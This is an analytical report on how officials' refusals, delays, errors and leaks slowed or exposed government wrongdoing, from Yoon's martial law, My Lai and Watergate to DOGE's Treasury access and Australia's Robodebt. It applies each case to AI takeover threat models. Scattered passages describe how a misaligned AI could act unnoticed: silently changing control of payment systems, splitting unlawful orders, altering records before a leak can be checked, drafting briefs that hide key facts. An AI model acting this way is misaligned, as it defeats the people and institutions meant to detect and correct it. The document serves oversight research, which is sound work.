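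The findings in the February judgment are not final, because both sides have appealed. The prosecution wants the death penalty and disputes the court's rejection of a retired commander's notes as evidence of preparations (The Korea Times, *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon on insurrection charges*, 2026). Yoon still argues that he meant only to warn the opposition. The appeal court will rule on 26 January 2027 (The Korea Times, *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case*, 2026).

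A required delay also failed that night. The constitution requires the cabinet to deliberate before a president declares martial law. Yoon briefly explained his purpose to the prime minister and nine ministers, gave them no chance to state their opinions and went ahead without their signatures. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case* reports that Yoon acted as soon as enough ministers were present, and that the Supreme Court in November 2026 considered the meeting little more than a formality that could not have constrained him.

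Law or military procedure required both the colonel's clearance and the cabinet's consent. The helicopters had to wait for clearance, at least for a while, but Yoon could go from the meeting to the cameras without the ministers' signatures because nothing physically depended on them. Procedures written into law cause delay only if somebody later in the process checks that the earlier steps have happened. Here, a broadcaster or a general would have had to ask to see the signatures before acting.

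### A takeover announced on television

Yoon declared martial law on television, so lawmakers learned of the operation as it began. In the timeline model, their detection time was practically zero and their response took 155 minutes, from 22:27 to 01:02. Because they had already been alerted, they could use almost every minute of the soldiers' later delays to travel to the Assembly.

Refusal, error and delay all slowed the soldiers, but opposition lawmakers do not seem to have gained any time from a leak before the broadcast. The police chiefs knew of the plan hours in advance and went on to help. Several ministers heard of it shortly before the declaration, and the former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, says he tried to talk Yoon out of it. Opposition lawmakers had speculated about martial law since the summer because of Yoon's military appointments, but none of the court findings or press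 accounts describes an insider warning them that evening.

A covert operation would have removed the lawmakers' head start. If Yoon had said nothing, their first warning might have been the sound of helicopters at 23:40. If they had again needed 155 minutes, they would have voted at 02:15, an hour after the second group of soldiers landed. The colonel's refusals, the snow and the unprepared crews would have delayed the soldiers by the same amount, but nobody in the Assembly would have known during that delay that soldiers were coming.

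Yoon could not easily have stayed silent for long, because martial law works only if people know they must obey it. A misaligned AI that quietly changed who controls a payment system or a database would not need to announce the change, so an official in the colonel's position would matter mainly as a witness. The colonel had received three requests from helicopter crews who would not properly explain their flights, which was reason enough to alert someone. But that would have meant telephoning somebody outside the chain of command, which is a different act from withholding clearance.

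The vote ended the operation only because the military accepted it. Troops at the election commission left, the brigade on the road turned back, and Yoon lifted martial law about three and a half hours after the vote. If he had ordered the soldiers to ignore the Assembly, the lawmakers would have needed many more officers to refuse.

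## How long government secrets last: leaks, resignations and quiet obstruction

Officials who break the law usually try to hide it, unlike President Yoon, who announced his operation on television. Several American cases are documented well enough to show how long the secrets lasted and how long the authorities then took to correct the wrongs.

Rumours may circulate for years before the public accepts that something happened. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, therefore counts a conspiracy as exposed only if a reputable news source has affirmed it. The table uses that definition. Correction in the table means that the practice stopped, or that a court, Congress or the agency itself acted on it.

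| Secret | People who may have known | Began | Exposed | Time to exposure | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massacre by American soldiers at My Lai, Vietnam | About 200 soldiers, plus pilots and officers | March 1968 | November 1969 | 20 months | A court martial convicted one officer 16 months later |
| Tuskegee syphilis study | Up to 6,700 | 1932 | July 1972 | 40 years | The study ended within months |
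| Misleading evidence from the FBI's forensic laboratory | About 500 | 1992 or earlier | 1998 | At least 6 years | A review of old convictions was still going on 18 years later |
| Wiretapping without warrants | Unknown | October 2001 | December 2005 | 4 years | A court began to supervise it 13 months later |
| Mass collection of internet and telephone data | Up to 30,000 | 2007 or earlier | June 2013 | At least 6 years | Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records 2 years later |

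In Tuskegee, Alabama, the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis for decades without telling them what they had, and withheld penicillin even after doctors knew it cured the disease. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, carried out both the wiretapping and the mass collection. President George W. Bush authorised the wiretapping after the attacks of September 2001, and Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, exposed the mass collection.

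Even the shortest of these intervals is far longer than the 30 days the payment transfer took in the timeline model. Late exposure can still help when the wrongdoing continues, as it did at Tuskegee, but the killing at My Lai was over within a day. A takeover that gives a misaligned AI lasting control would be closer to My Lai, in that exposure would come too late to stop it. Leaks can come sooner, as in Copenhagen, but Duckwitz knew the date of the raid and had a reason to hurry.

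### Grimes's leak rate

The physicist David Robert Grimes used three of these cases to estimate how often people give secrets away. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that a faked moon landing, for example, could not have stayed secret. His formula resembles the reporting formula in the timeline model. Let p be the probability that any one person exposes the secret in a given year, deliberately or by accident, and N the number of people who know it. The probability that at least one of them does so in that year is

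φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

and the probability that the secret comes out within t years is

L = 1 − exp(−tφ)

Grimes estimated p from the known cases, assuming that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. For PRISM, the NSA's programme for collecting data from internet companies, he used 30,000 people and six years, which gives a p of about 4 in a million. Tuskegee gives almost the same rate, with 6,700 people and 25 years. The FBI laboratory, with 500 people and six years, gives 245 in a million.

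He deliberately used the lowest rate for his predictions, which makes secrets last longer. If all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak had known that the moon landing was fake, the probability of exposure would have passed 95 per cent after 3.7 years.

The same rate gives a very different result for a secret shared by 1,000 people. φ is then about 0.004, so the probability of exposure after ten years is only 4 per cent, and it takes about 170 years to reach 50 per cent. This fits badly with Grimes's claim that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people "quickly become untenable". With the FBI rate, the ten-year probability is 89 per cent. The model is therefore of little use for a secret of this size unless we know which rate applies.

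Much of the uncertainty comes from the headcounts. Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff, aware that far fewer people probably knew of PRISM. In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, Robbins (2017) suggests that the true number could have been in the hundreds or even tens. If it was 100, the same calculation gives a rate of about 1,200 in a million, 300 times Grimes's figure.

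The length of the Tuskegee secret is also disputed. Grimes started counting in 1947, when, in his view, the availability of penicillin made the study unethical. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that the doctors had deceived the men since 1932. He is right that a measure of secrecy should start when the deception did, although using 40 years instead of 25 lowers the estimated rate by only about 40 per cent. A greater difficulty is that the researchers published their results in medical journals throughout, so the 40 years partly measure how long readers took to object.

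### A correction and a sample of exposed secrets

Three days after Grimes's paper appeared, a reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that its formula fails when the number of conspirators changes. For 5,000 conspirators with an average age of 40, Grimes had calculated that the probability of exposure would rise to 38 per cent after 29 years and then fall as people died. But this was a cumulative probability, which cannot fall because a secret that has come out stays out.

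Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced tφ with the sum of the yearly risks over the whole period, written as an integral:

L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ φ(s) ds)

The corrected curves never fall. His main results assumed a constant number of people, so they did not change.

Even after the correction, φ is a probability and can't exceed 1 however many people know the secret, so the chance of exposure takes about three years to reach 95 per cent even with unlimited conspirators. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used weeks instead of years and found that a secret shared by 886,640 drug company employees would reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure in 45 weeks. With yearly units and the same underlying rate, it would take 3.1 years. The formula from the timeline model has no such limit and gives 44 weeks. The choice of units hardly matters when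 only a few hundred people know the secret.

The most relevant objection for governments is that Grimes studied only secrets that came out. Suppose 100 similar secrets each have a 10 per cent chance of exposure within six years, so about ten come out. A researcher who looks only at those ten, and assumes that each had at least an even chance of exposure, will overestimate the leak rate more than sixfold. Hagen points out that researchers can't correct for this by counting the secrets that survived, because outsiders don't know about them.

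Grimes acknowledged the possible bias but thought his inflated headcounts more than offset it. The headcounts do push the estimate in the opposite direction, but there are no data on which effect is larger.

Still, the cases give some idea of how optimistic the timeline model's invented rate was. Applying Grimes's method to My Lai, with 200 soldiers and 20 months, gives about 2,700 in a million per year, the highest of the four rates. In the original payment-transfer example, the My Lai rate would cut the probability of a timely report from 0.70 to less than 0.01, and Grimes's lowest rate would cut it to about one in 75,000.

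These figures are probably too pessimistic. They include only disclosures that convinced the public, but a report to a judge might be enough to suspend the transfer. Averaging over years also hides any burst of reporting at the start, such as the forms that students in Amsterdam posted within minutes. Even so, at the historical rates, it is hard to rely on ordinary gossip to stop something that takes only weeks.

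A high leak rate also does little to expose a small group. Ross notes that arguments of this kind cannot rule out a conspiracy that starts small and never needs new members. At the FBI rate, a group of ten would have about a 1 per cent chance of being exposed within five years. An AI that did most of the planning itself might need even fewer people who understood the plan.

### People who never agreed to keep quiet

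Grimes's model is about conspirators committed to keeping the secret. But the people who exposed his three cases had not joined a conspiracy, as the philosopher M Dentith objected in a critique Hagen discusses. Frederic Whitehurst worked in the FBI laboratory but took no part in the misconduct he exposed. Peter Buxtun learned of the Tuskegee study through his job at the Public Health Service. Hagen adds that these people were still insiders, because they worked for the institutions concerned and could see things the public could not.

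Officials in this position have less reason to stay silent than the people who commit the crime, because talking does not incriminate them and they have not spent years justifying the practice to themselves.

My Lai gives some support to this. Hugh Thompson, the helicopter pilot who reported the killing the same day, did not belong to either of the two infantry companies that carried it out. No member of those companies reported the crimes, according to Digital History's *Summary of Peers Report*, which covers the Army's later inquiry under Lieutenant General William Peers. Many of these soldiers had committed no crime themselves, so innocence alone was not enough to make them report what happened. Their captain told them not to discuss the incident and advised one man not to write to his congressman.

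If a misaligned AI used a ministry for its own ends, most of the officials involved would be more like Buxtun than like conspirators, because they would have agreed to process payments, not to help with a takeover. Their leak rate could be well above Grimes's estimate if they understood what they saw. Secrecy laws could lower it. Hagen describes how the government prosecuted Thomas Drake, an NSA employee who spoke to a newspaper after his complaints through official channels had failed.

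### A warning on the first morning at My Lai

Thompson's report shows how little an early warning can achieve. On 16 March 1968 he was flying low over the village when he saw soldiers killing civilians, and he landed several times to try to stop them. Shortly before noon he reported the killings to his company commander, Major Frederic Watke. Other pilots and crewmen confirmed his account and estimated that more than 100 people were dead.

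Watke reported the allegations to Lieutenant Colonel Frank Barker, who commanded the operation. Barker later replied that he had found nothing to support them. Watke thought Barker was lying, but waited until ten that night to tell his own battalion commander.

That afternoon, Colonel Oran Henderson, the brigade commander, ordered troops to go back and count the dead. Major General Samuel Koster, who commanded the division, heard the order on the radio and cancelled it. The next day, Watke and his superior gave Koster's deputy a milder version of Thompson's report. Koster then had Henderson investigate, although Henderson had been flying over the area during the attack.

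Henderson interviewed Thompson. He also gathered 30 to 40 soldiers, praised their performance and asked them as a group whether they had seen any atrocities. In April a Vietnamese district chief wrote that American troops had allegedly killed more than 400 people in one hamlet and 90 in another. Henderson nevertheless concluded in a two-page report on 24 April that artillery and crossfire had accidentally killed 20 civilians. Peers's inquiry found that Henderson's investigation had been a pretence.

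Officers who could have acted learned of the killing within hours, but they were responsible for the troops and had reason to hide what they had done. A report to someone implicated in the wrongdoing should not count as detection, even if that person could stop it.

A year later, in March 1969, a letter sent outside the chain of command succeeded. Its author, Ronald Ridenhour, was a former soldier who had heard about the My Lai massacre from men who were there. He described it in detail and gave the map coordinates, according to ABA Journal's *Sept. 5, 1969*. The House Armed Services Committee made inquiries, and the Army charged Lieutenant William Calley with murder on 5 September. In November, more than 30 newspapers carried Seymour Hersh's report of the charges, according to *Seymour Hersh breaks My Lai Massacre story* (2009).

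Thompson, an eyewitness, reported the killings much sooner than Ridenhour, but Ridenhour's letter reached people who had not taken part and could investigate. Peers delivered his report, the full account, in March 1970, but the government did not release it until November 1974, according to The Nation's *The Untold Story of My Lai* (2018). History News Network's *The Whistleblowers of the My Lai Massacre* puts the number of villagers killed at 504.

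### Leaks that waited for proof or a publisher

Officials leaked the warrantless wiretapping to the New York Times before the presidential election of November 2004, but the paper held the story for more than a year after the White House argued that publication would damage national security. It published on 16 December 2005, when one of its reporters, James Risen, was about to reveal the programme in a book. At least a quarter of the four years before the programme was exposed therefore passed after officials had talked to journalists.

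*Snitches Get Stitches* (2020) models whistleblowing as a contest between people with unequal power. In the model, if the wrongdoer can coerce the reporter, the story won't come out, and the reporter may also betray the source. In 2004, the White House delayed a story past an election through persuasion alone. A source can reduce this risk by going to several newspapers.

Readers may also ignore a published leak. In 2006 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, said his company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Hagen recounts that newspapers reported it and Congress took an interest, but little happened. Drake and another NSA employee, Bill Binney, had no more success. Seven years later, Snowden brought documents, which were much harder to dismiss.

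Buxtun, too, tried several times to draw attention to the Tuskegee study before the story broke. According to Hagen, a group of Black professionals had earlier sent an editorial about it to The New York Times and The Washington Post and heard nothing back.

Some disbelief is reasonable, because false confessions and invented leaks are also common. Hagen argues that the outcome depends partly on how easily opponents can discredit the source, whether there is proof, and whether the accused can offer a less damaging explanation. Automation could make documents easier to copy but also easier to fake. An AI that controlled a ministry's records could alter the originals before an investigator compared them with the leaked copies.

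### Resignations in public and in private

Refusal can alert the public much faster than these leaks did. On 20 October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Cox had demanded recordings of Nixon's conversations. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his post. Robert Bork, the next in line, dismissed Cox the same evening.

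The two refusals barely delayed Nixon, who needed only one willing official and found him within hours. But the departures were public, and Washington received a large number of protests over what became known as the Saturday Night Massacre. Within three days Nixon agreed to hand over the recordings Cox had wanted, and within two weeks the administration had to appoint another special prosecutor. Nixon resigned the following August, after the Supreme Court ordered him to release more tapes.

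The resignations alone did not force Nixon from office. Hagen notes that evidence from Deep Throat, the newspapers' secret source, was not enough either, and that many of the crimes might never have become widely acknowledged without the tapes. The resignations helped because they showed Congress and the public that the president was trying to stop an investigation. The officials who resigned did not have to reveal a secret file, because the order itself was alarming.

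A similar conflict in March 2004 stayed private. James Comey, the acting attorney general, refused to certify that the surveillance programme was lawful, and Bush renewed it without the Justice Department's signature. When Comey and other senior officials prepared to resign, Bush agreed to changes. The officials therefore affected the programme more directly than Richardson affected Cox's dismissal, but the public did not learn that the programme existed until 21 months later. If Bush had let them resign, their departure might have exposed it sooner.

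A planner who expects refusal therefore has an incentive to settle quietly with objectors. A small concession can keep an objector in office and keep the operation secret.

### Requests that aides did not carry out

Robert Mueller found in his 2019 report that President Donald Trump's efforts to influence the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election had mostly failed, largely because people around him "declined to carry out orders or accede to his requests".

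In June 2017 Trump called Don McGahn, the White House counsel, and told him to have Mueller removed. McGahn decided to resign rather than do it. By his account, he left Trump with the impression that he would pass the instruction on, but he never did. Two days later Trump dictated a message for Corey Lewandowski, his former campaign manager, to take to the attorney general, telling him to limit the investigation to future elections. Lewandowski gave it to a White House official, who did not deliver it either.

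This was closer to Milgram's participants pressing the lowest switch than to Richardson's resignation. It was more effective than the refusals of 1973 in that Mueller kept his job and finished the investigation. But it alerted hardly anyone at the time. The press didn't report the order to remove Mueller until seven months after it was given, and the full account took almost two years to come out.

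Quiet obstruction depends on someone who gives orders by telephone and does not keep checking whether they are carried out. Trump asked Lewandowski about the message a month later, but it was still never delivered. If software had tracked each instruction, McGahn would have had to comply or refuse openly.

### Access to the Treasury's payment systems

In January 2025 the new administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, wanted its people to have access to the system through which the US Treasury pays out more than five trillion dollars a year. David Lebryk, the Treasury's most senior career official, objected. The Treasury put him on leave, and he announced his retirement on 31 January. The Treasury secretary approved the access at about the same time.

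Lebryk delayed the access for only a matter of days, which shows how little an objection can achieve when a superior can move the objector aside. The case is not evidence of an exposed crime, because the legality of the access was disputed. The administration said that the purpose was to find waste and fraud and that the team could only read the data.

His departure also served as a warning. Newspapers reported it immediately and explained the disagreement. Nineteen states sued, and on 8 February a federal judge temporarily barred political appointees and DOGE staff from the systems. That was eight days after the retirement announcement, slightly sooner than the court acts in the invented payment transfer. A judge later let trained DOGE staff use the systems again.

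In the meantime, an error weakened the safeguards. Treasury officials told the court that they had mistakenly given one DOGE engineer permission to change data in one of the payment databases, when he should only have been able to read it. They discovered the mistake the next day and said they had found no sign that he had used the permission. An AI system with the same permission could have made thousands of changes overnight.

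## What happened when governments automated decisions

Under the scheme known as Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services demanded money back from welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019, claiming that it had overpaid them. The case is useful because the scheme ran unlawfully for years in a democracy with courts, watchdogs and a free press. It is not evidence about misaligned AI itself, since the program behind it did simple arithmetic and had no aims of its own. Two inquiries, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), examined what officials knew and what they did about it.

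### From 20,000 reviews a year to 783,000

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so someone who works for part of the year can lawfully receive benefits during the rest. Since 2004 the department had compared the earnings that recipients declared with the pay that employers reported to the tax office. *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman's report on complaints about the new automated scheme, also describes the old procedure. The comparison produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Compliance officers investigated only the 20,000 or so that seemed most serious, because each one took a lot of work. They could use legal powers to get pay records from employers.

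Under Robodebt, a program sent the letters, and the department stopped asking employers for pay records. Recipients had to supply them instead, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. If a recipient did not reply or left gaps, the program used an average in place of the missing figures. The department expected to carry out 783,000 reviews in the financial year 2016–17, about 39 times as many as before. According to Information Age, the aim was to raise as many debts in a week as the department usually raised in a year.

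Suppose a casual worker earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year. She earns nothing in the other half, when she receives benefits and truthfully declares no income. Her pay averages 1,000 dollars a fortnight over the whole year. The program therefore counts 1,000 dollars of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits, or 13,000 dollars in all. The same calculation would be correct for somebody with steady pay.

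Officers seldom used averaging before Robodebt. When they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income had been regular, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's summary of the royal commission's report. Robodebt used the same calculation without a person checking whether it made sense.

Officers also made mistakes, but different officers made different ones. If they got one case in twenty wrong, 20,000 reviews would produce about 1,000 unrelated errors. The program applied the same faulty assumption to everybody whose pay it had to average. In 2014 the department compared averaged debts with debts officers had calculated by hand, and just over 95 per cent differed. That figure does not show how large the differences were, and Glenn noted that averaging sometimes favoured the recipient. Still, the department had a strong indication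 before it launched the scheme that the method was inaccurate.

| Protection | When officers reviewed each case | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | An officer could decline to raise a debt she thought was wrong | The program needed no officer's consent to send a letter |
| Delay | Staff had time for about 20,000 reviews a year | The department expected 783,000 |
| Error | Different officers made different mistakes | Everyone with irregular pay risked the same mistake |
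| Leakage | Recipients and officers could complain | Many more recipients had something to complain about |

The limit on staff time had unintentionally protected people. At 20,000 reviews a year, the department would have needed 39 years to complete the reviews it planned for 2016–17. The limit also protected people who really had been overpaid, which is why ministers looking for savings wanted to remove it.

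A uniform error is easier to undo once someone in authority accepts that it is an error. In 2020 the government cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It could not have corrected a thousand unrelated mistakes by officers all at once.

### Legal advice that disappeared from the proposal

The officials at Human Services who developed the idea thought an existing section of the law allowed averaging, but it did so only in specific circumstances. Neither of the two officials mainly responsible was a lawyer. The legal experts worked at another ministry, the Department of Social Services. In November 2014 they advised that averaged debts might be inconsistent with the law, but LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, reports that the royal commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time.

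The objection reached Human Services in January 2015. Mark Withnell, a general manager there, sent it to his staff for comment with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". Their reply did not address the legal point. Withnell then redrafted the brief to the minister, and the new draft no longer mentioned averaging or the need to change the law. Social Services got the need to change the law put back in, but a reader could not easily tell that averaging was the reason for it.

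The proposal that went to a cabinet committee on 25 March 2015 did not mention averaging either. It promised "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The committee approved it along with the rest of the social services budget, which contained 51 proposals.

Ministers who read only that document had no reason to refuse. In the invented example of the 400 frozen accounts, an AI split up an unlawful order so that no official would recognise it. Officials at Human Services had much the same effect on ministers by deleting a word. Software that drafts proposals for ministers could do this too, without having to email colleagues asking them to keep quiet.

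The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that Withnell had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading officers of Social Services while they prepared the submission. It made the same finding about Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, for intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people, including Scott Morrison, who had been the minister and later became prime minister, and Kathryn Campbell, who had led Human Services. It referred no one for prosecution because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court.

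When Wilson received clear advice against the plan in January 2015, she replied that she was concerned and promised to raise it with Human Services and tell the head of her own department. Two years later she misled the watchdog about the 2014 advice. By then the scheme was running, and admitting that it was unlawful would have meant admitting that her department had let it start. An official who objects to a plan early may therefore become less likely to expose it over time.

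### Four months to detect and three years to stop

The department ran a pilot from April 2015. From July 2015 its staff applied the new method by hand to about 100,000 discrepancies, and full automation began in September 2016. By the end of that year the scheme had drawn heavy public criticism. The Ombudsman's office told the Parliament of Australia that it had received 331 complaints about the scheme between November 2016 and March 2017. That is about one complaint for every 380 people sent debt notices in 2016, although the two periods overlap only partly.

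There were few complaints, but they came quickly. Counting from full automation, the public noticed within about four months. Automation may even have helped them notice, because it produced so many letters so quickly that newspapers could easily find people who had received one. In January 2017 the department paused the scheme to make improvements.

The protection failed at the next stage, when Glenn reported in April that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department at the time and that the scheme complied with the law, and the department resumed it. According to the Australian Government, most of the people targeted were reviewed after early 2017, when the department carried out 681,292 reviews. A permanent pause would therefore have spared most of the people targeted.

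Glenn's office had received the 2014 legal advice, but with an incorrect explanation that it applied to an earlier, different plan. The office didn't receive the 2014 instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the plan was the same.

Critics had claimed an error rate of 20 per cent, because about one in five people who contacted the department turned out to owe nothing. Glenn replied that this was not an error rate, because the proportion had been similar when officers did the work. But the figure covered only people who had made contact. It did not measure how often the program was wrong about those who never answered, whose pay it was most likely to average. Glenn's test of whether a debt was accurate on the available information is also weak when the department has stopped collecting the information that could disprove the debt.

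The Commonwealth Ombudsman continued to check how well the scheme treated its users. In April 2019, seven months before the scheme ended, it announced that the departments had made "significant progress" on its recommendations about usability, transparency and fairness (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2019).

Tribunals did better on the law. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* mentions numerous Administrative Appeals Tribunal decisions that rejected averaging. Each decision could help the person who had appealed, but the program kept using the rule for everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended publishing important tribunal decisions and bringing them to senior officials' attention, so that a finding about one person's debt could lead to a change in the rule.

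In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that aspects of averaging were unlawful. The government stopped using averages as the sole basis for debts in November, almost three years after the pause. The New Daily (2023) reports that the Federal Court also ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, that the government had wrongly recovered more than 750 million dollars from 381,000 people, and that it settled with victims for 1.2 billion dollars in 2020. The average sum recovered was about 2,000 dollars per person. Few people would risk the cost of suing alone over that amount, which may help explain why no court ruled sooner.

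The public could respond to Robodebt only because the program sent a letter to every person it harmed. People took four months to notice the problem, and they would probably take longer to notice a concealed operation. Stopping Robodebt took three years even though it operated openly, so other open operations could also take years to stop.

### Staff without a step to withhold

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services, wrote to the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, in early 2017. She feared that others were misleading Campbell about the robodebt scheme, and warned of "a very dramatic change" in how the department assessed income and recovered debts, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service* quotes her objection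 that "we should not be the ones stealing from our customers". The department did not act on her warning, and according to The Canberra Times she resigned that July because she felt she had no other option.

Taylor understood the problem and had the courage to write to the most senior person in the department about it. But her report stayed inside the organisation responsible for the scheme. The Army's first investigation of My Lai had the same weakness.

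Taylor's refusal to take part would not have stopped the letters either, because the Robodebt program did not need her clearance in the way the helicopters in Seoul needed Colonel Kim's. Officers could explain a debt by phone or help a recipient enter payslips, but the program could raise the next debt without them.

Others had reason to keep quiet. The Canberra Times reported an official's testimony that a superior had screamed at her for about an hour and that she had never complained. The royal commission also heard that a public servant had tried to "switch off" the automation. In July 2026 another compliance officer, Jeannie-Marie Blake, sued the Commonwealth over mistreatment that she says followed her objections and her part in the inquiry. She says she had thought it was wrong to average incomes, according to Neilson (2026) in *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her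 over robodebt involvement*. No court has ruled on these allegations.

Keeping officers in their old role would not necessarily have prevented the scheme. In the year before the program was ready, staff applied the new method themselves, to five times as many discrepancies as they had investigated in a normal year. Few used the opportunity to refuse that automation later removed, and enough complied for the work to get done. Most participants in Milgram's laboratory also complied.

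### Bovens and Zouridis on who exercises judgement

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, had described this kind of change long before Robodebt. Their paper *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002) drew on the Dutch agencies for student grants and traffic fines. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official meets the applicant and uses her own judgement. In a screen-level bureaucracy, she works through a computer form that limits what she can decide. In a system-level bureaucracy, the computer decides the routine cases. Judgement then moves from officials to the designers, lawyers and managers who turn the law into software, and whose choices apply to every case the software decides.

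The important decision at Human Services was to treat average income as real income when a recipient didn't provide better information. A handful of officials made it in 2014 and 2015, before any debt existed. Refusal could have prevented it only if someone in that group understood the law and objected before the program started.

Suppose, as an invented figure, that each official independently has a 0.1 probability of refusing to apply an unlawful rule. Among 200 case officers, about 20 would refuse, and the chance that none would is less than one in a billion. Among four designers of an automated system, the chance that none would refuse is 0.66. The officers' refusals would spare only some of the recipients, whereas one designer's refusal might stop the whole scheme, so automation does not always weaken refusal. But it makes the outcome depend on very few people, and a planner needs to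 persuade or deceive only them. Officers averaged incomes by hand in 2015, which suggests that 0.1 may be too high.

Software can also take over the designers' power. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, extend the idea of a system-level bureaucracy to AI that matches skilled adults at most intellectual work. They expect such systems to automate judgement inside agencies and recommend that governments keep meaningful human oversight. If an AI both wrote and applied the rule, the government would no longer need even the small group that decided on averaging. Predictions about a fully automated executive start from that possibility.

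### The Dutch benefits affair and a quiet public record

In a comparable scandal in the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) cites an assessment by the Venice Commission, a body of constitutional experts, which attributed the repeated errors and late correction to rigid enforcement, weak procedural safeguards and a lack of effective remedies. These faults in law and procedure would have harmed parents even if officials had handled every file by hand, although routine processing makes it easier to overlook the individual case.

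As in Australia, the people affected knew something was wrong, but the institutions meant to help them were slow to fix it. Drawing on both affairs, Xuechen Niu argues that capable, highly digitised administrations may absorb their failures internally, so that the public hears about fewer of them even if just as many occur.

The title refers to Chinese ministers who gained power by controlling what reached the emperor. Tang emperors, for example, found the regular bureaucracy too slow for military orders and used palace eunuchs as messengers instead. The eunuchs came to decide which reports had priority, so the emperors lost control of their information, and the eunuchs eventually held more power than the chancellor. According to Niu, an AI that selects documents and drafts decisions is in a similar position.

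Niu tested part of this argument with data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. He measured digitisation with a United Nations index of online government services. He measured public visibility by whether the AI Incident Database, a collection of failures and controversies drawn largely from news reports, listed any incident for a given country and year. He compared each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting national differences, and allowed for a general trend.

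When a country's online services improved, the database was less likely to contain an incident from it the following year. A rise of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 index was associated with a drop of about ten percentage points in that probability. This result narrowly missed the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. The result from a different statistical model met the threshold, but that model covered only six of the countries, because the other four had incidents in every year or in none. In a separate analysis, Niu found no clear relation between digitisation and the number of incidents per inhabitant.

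Another explanation is that better-run states have fewer failures. Niu accepts that his data cannot rule this out, since a government that solves its problems and one that hides them would both show no failures on record. He leans towards concealment, partly because of Robodebt and the Dutch affair.

Robodebt fits his argument poorly. He suggests that the system filtered out people's suffering until the scale of the injustice forced a royal commission, and that a manual bureaucracy would have collapsed under the complaints much earlier. But heavy criticism began within months of full automation, and the department hired many temporary staff to handle enquiries. The government defended the system for almost three years after its failure became public, so ministers lacked the willingness to act more than they lacked information.

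The measures also match the theory only loosely. The database includes failures by private companies, such as accidents with self-driving cars, which would not pass through a government's online services. Researchers could test the theory better by having independent officers audit a random sample of decisions in many agencies and comparing the error rate with the number of failures that became public. If the more digitised agencies made fewer errors, they would be safer, but if they made as many errors as the others and fewer became public, Niu would be right.

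### Which steps governments had automated by late 2026

The US government's inventory of its own AI uses, issued in April 2026, lists 3,611. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that the total more than doubled within a year. The inventory counts uses rather than decisions, so a tool that schedules meetings can count as much as one that checks benefit claims.

Surveys give an even less certain picture. In one widely reported survey, 53 per cent of federal technology executives said they were exploring or piloting AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and a further 15 per cent said they already used them. ServiceNow, which sells such agents, sponsored the survey, and "exploring" can mean very little. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development concluded in September 2025 that governments trailed the private sector and that their AI projects often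 remained pilots, according to The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026).

The examples that these two outlets describe mostly involve preparing decisions.

| Work that software does | Where | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and summarising texts | French public sector | Remain in their posts, since the government says it will not accept AI that replaces civil servants |
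| Collecting patients' details | US Department of Veterans Affairs | Provide the treatment |
| Processing requests from taxpayers | US Internal Revenue Service | Make final decisions and release money, according to the software's supplier |
| Assisting with product reviews before and after approval | US Food and Drug Administration | Review products with the software's help |

Even if a person still makes the final decision, he may see only what the software has prepared. Robodebt also went to a cabinet committee for a final decision, and the committee approved it. Keeping that step formally preserves the chance of refusal, but the protection is weak if only the software reads the original documents.

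The assurance about the Internal Revenue Service comes from an executive at Salesforce, which supplies the agents, so it describes the company's intentions, not an audit finding. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned in March 2026 that job cuts had left the tax service with fewer people able to develop and support AI tools. Those staff are also among the most likely to notice when a tool goes wrong.

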